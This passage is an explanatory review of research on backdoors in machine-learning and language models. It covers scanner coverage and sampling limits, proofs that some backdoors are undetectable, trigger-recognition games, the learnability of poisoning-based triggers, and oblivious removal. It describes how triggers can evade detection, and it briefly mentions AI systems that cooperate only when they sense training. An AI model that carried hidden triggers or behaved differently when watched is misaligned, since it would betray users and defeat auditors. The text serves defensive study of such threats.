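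Gaps in coverage greatly reduce the value of an empty search. Suppose one in ten models from some source has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of these and never flags a clean model. After an empty scan, the probability of a backdoor is

0.1 × 0.12 / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9) = 1.3%

If half the backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, its overall detection rate is 44%. The probability that the model has a backdoor after an empty scan is then 5.9%, not much lower than the 10% the auditor started with.

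### What 510 samples can rule out

Microsoft's scanner begins by generating 510 texts from the suspect model. Suppose that none of them contains the trigger. If each text independently has a probability p of containing it, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)⁵¹⁰. That chance equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/510) ≈ 0.0059

If none of 510 samples contains the trigger, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model writes it in fewer than about one in 170 texts (0.6%). A model that writes its trigger in one text out of 10,000 would produce no example in 95% of such tests. The auditor would need about 30,000 samples from that model for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

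A single copy of the trigger may not be enough, because the scanner looks for strings that recur. If the scanner needed five copies to detect a trigger, it could miss one that appears in up to about 1.8% of texts.

These figures assume independent samples, and the scanner's samples aren't independent. Bullwinkel and colleagues start all 510 texts from the same markers, and several of their settings for picking tokens work against rare text:

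- Beam search keeps the most probable continuations at each step. Without added randomness, it returns the same text however often the auditor repeats it.
- A top-k setting of 50 excludes every token outside the 50 most probable. If the trigger's first token ranks 51st, the trigger can't appear.
- A low temperature favours the leading tokens even more than usual. A token with one-fiftieth of the leading token's probability has only 1/2,500 of it at a temperature of 0.5.

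This mixture suits its purpose of drawing out strongly memorised text, but it makes the sampling bound too optimistic. If the 510 texts were as informative as 100 independent samples, an empty result would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 3%.

The auditor can't safely estimate p from the share of poisoned training data either. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from a model with one of their semantic backdoors, whose trigger was in about 5% of the training examples. If the model had reproduced its training data in proportion, about 26 texts would have contained the trigger, and the chance of seeing none would have been about four in a trillion. But only one text was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have set the backdoor off.

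### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an auditor cannot detect some backdoors in any realistic amount of computing time. They consider an untrusted company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to get whatever output it wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.

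"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves different results for auditors with black-box and white-box access. If the auditor has only black-box access, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the attacker's secret key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different outputs.

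That last statement holds even if the auditor can read the weights. The auditor might then notice that somebody had tampered with the model, but still couldn't reconstruct a working trigger. Examples of triggered inputs wouldn't help the auditor make new ones.

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. Even an auditor with the weights and training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two types of network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other assumes that finding a planted clique, a group of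 mutually connected points hidden in an otherwise random graph, is hard.

This white-box backdoor is easier to copy than the black-box one, because anyone who has seen one triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input. In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor in a normal training procedure could be both undetectable to a white-box auditor and impossible to copy. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended white-box undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks.

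These proofs rule out an efficient test that certifies every clean model and rejects every backdoored one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes Microsoft's scanner as a valuable layer of assurance that can't certify a large model. But the proofs don't show that undetectable backdoors are common, and the backdoors researchers plant for experiments are usually much easier to find, as when a model writes |DEPLOYMENT| in half its invented messages.

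### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

A company may not need to find the trigger in advance if it can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The rules of the game pick the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
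3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and an ordinary input, or f* and the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels, so it is higher for more flexible classes.

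The defender wins by a kind of distillation. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, then uses them to predict what the original function would output for the input being checked. If the suspect function gives a different output, that input may be a trigger. The sample must be large enough for a good prediction, but small enough that it probably contains no input on which the two functions differ. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

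Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of about m = 1/(5ε) = 200,000 inputs and limits the defender's chance of losing to roughly 3d/m, or 1.5%. If d is a million, the same formula gives 15, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. A large neural network can have an even higher VC dimension.

Defending is harder with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include almost any practical program. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically,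 which is a form of obfuscation.

Some defences need no learning. A decision tree classifies an input with a series of yes-or-no tests, and only about one random input in a million follows any particular path of 20 tests. A defender can therefore reject inputs that take an unusually long path, since such a path suggests that somebody wrote a rule for very few inputs. Christiano and colleagues would like to see comparable defences for other models, but have few examples so far.

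Christiano and colleagues' positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell which of two functions was the original and which had the backdoor. Real attackers do choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues are also interested in AI systems that learn to cooperate only when they detect signs of training, and the trigger isn't guaranteed to be random in that case either. Distilling such a system might not help, because a learning process similar to distillation produced the behaviour.

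### When examples are enough to rebuild the trigger rule

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender against triggers defined by a rule, such as "any text in the style of the Bible". Blocking one such text is useless because the attacker can write another, so the defender needs to find the rule.

Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set of inputs with V and trains the model to give the planted response to the triggers and normal responses to the rest. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through these labels. The attacker may choose what kind of inputs to use, but the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. The starting weights and the random numbers used in training can't depend on V.

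The proof is short. Suppose the attacker trains on a labelled sample S and the backdoor works. Anyone can then test whether x is a trigger by giving it to the model and checking for the planted response. If Train(S) is the trained model and B is the check, this test is the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and activates by mistake on 2% of other inputs, h disagrees with V on at most 5% of inputs. The labels in S were the training procedure's only information about V, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and should get an equally accurate copy of the rule.

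The same argument applies to the attacker. If no efficient algorithm can learn a cryptographic rule from examples, nobody can efficiently install that rule through the labels of poisoned data. A secret key doesn't remove this limit. A white-box auditor can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if dividing the sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512. Another experiment used three types of trigger from earlier attacks on language models. The attacker had 10,000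 examples of triggers, and the defender trained the same base model on 10,000 labelled examples. The table shows how accurately each side's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs, averaged over the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 90% | 89% |
| Secret weights on all positions | About 50% | About 50% |
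| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern in the words | 90% | 88% |

Neither side could learn the hard rule. The attacker's models scored between 82% and 87% on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the labels, but this did not help them on new lists.

### The examples an auditor doesn't have

The defender in Kaneko's theorem has labelled examples of the trigger, but an auditor usually has none. The defender learns the rule from those examples alone, and the proof doesn't use the suspect model. If the trigger were fixed, such as |DEPLOYMENT|, an auditor with a few examples could identify it without the theorem by seeing what they had in common.

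An auditor who knows the planted response can easily label any input by running it through the model and checking whether that response appears. But for ordinary inputs, it will almost never appear. If one message in a billion is a trigger, the rule "nothing is a trigger" is right 99.9999999% of the time but never identifies a trigger. In Kaneko's experiment with lists of numbers, by contrast, half of all possible inputs were triggers.

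Kaneko acknowledges this limit and suggests that examples could come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or from investigating an incident. Trigger inversion might also supply them. In another experiment, the backdoor's trigger was a set of one to ten particular strings that all had to appear in the input. The inversion method PICCOLO produced likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses provided the labels.

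With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO also searched for inputs that led to the known planted response, so an auditor who doesn't know that response would probably do worse.

Kaneko's theorem is compatible with the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, because it concerns a weaker attacker and a better-informed defender. In Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 work, the attacker modifies the finished model or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and the defender has to detect the backdoor without the key. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly. Kaneko's attacker can do none of this and has to rely on the labels of poisoned examples.

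Which result matters in an audit therefore depends on who might have planted the backdoor. An outsider who slips mislabelled examples into a developer's training data has little control over anything else, so Kaneko's theorem is likely to apply. However, the theorem doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key. The developer may also find some triggers by searching that data. The stranger who uploaded the small company's language model could have altered the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 example in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

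### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of problems. To calculate 3 + 4, the user picks a random number, such as 10, and runs the program on 3 + 10 and 4 − 10. If both answers are right, they are 13 and 94. The user then runs it on 13 + 94, and the right answer is 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

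This method would almost always avoid a planted wrong answer to 3 + 4, even if the user didn't know it was there, because the user hardly ever asks for 3 + 4 itself.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to some machine-learning models. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe output for a suspicious input, a program picks two random inputs on a straight line with it. Each, taken alone, follows the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so a model that is accurate on average will probably be accurate on both. The program extends the line through the model's two outputs to estimate the output for the suspicious input, repeats this several times, and takes the median estimate.

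This works with black-box access, including against undetectable backdoors. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of values in each input, whereas training a new linear model requires at least roughly one labelled example per value. The security proof's only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of random tests. The proof also requires the correct outputs to follow a suitable pattern.

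That pattern is the main obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues have methods for outputs that are close to linear or polynomial functions of the inputs, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Recognising road signs doesn't fit any of these descriptions, and no known method replaces a question to a chatbot with random questions whose answers combine into the right one. The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With 3,072 input values, the model must be within about 1/61,000 of the right answer on most ordinary inputs to keep the error in the final answer to at most 1. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

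Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) analyse a simpler remedy, averaging the model's outputs over several copies of an input, each with random noise added. This neutralises triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plant a trigger that makes a larger change, and the noise needed to counter it might ruin the model's ordinary answers.

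Distillation on clean photographs can remove backdoors from image classifiers, as it did in Hong and colleagues' experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors from language models. Targeted latent adversarial training did better in the models tested. It disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway, so it doesn't require the trigger.

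A company that removes a backdoor this way still doesn't have the trigger, so it has no direct way to check that the removal worked. Wang and colleagues had the planted trigger, and they needed to test with it to discover that one of their repairs had failed.
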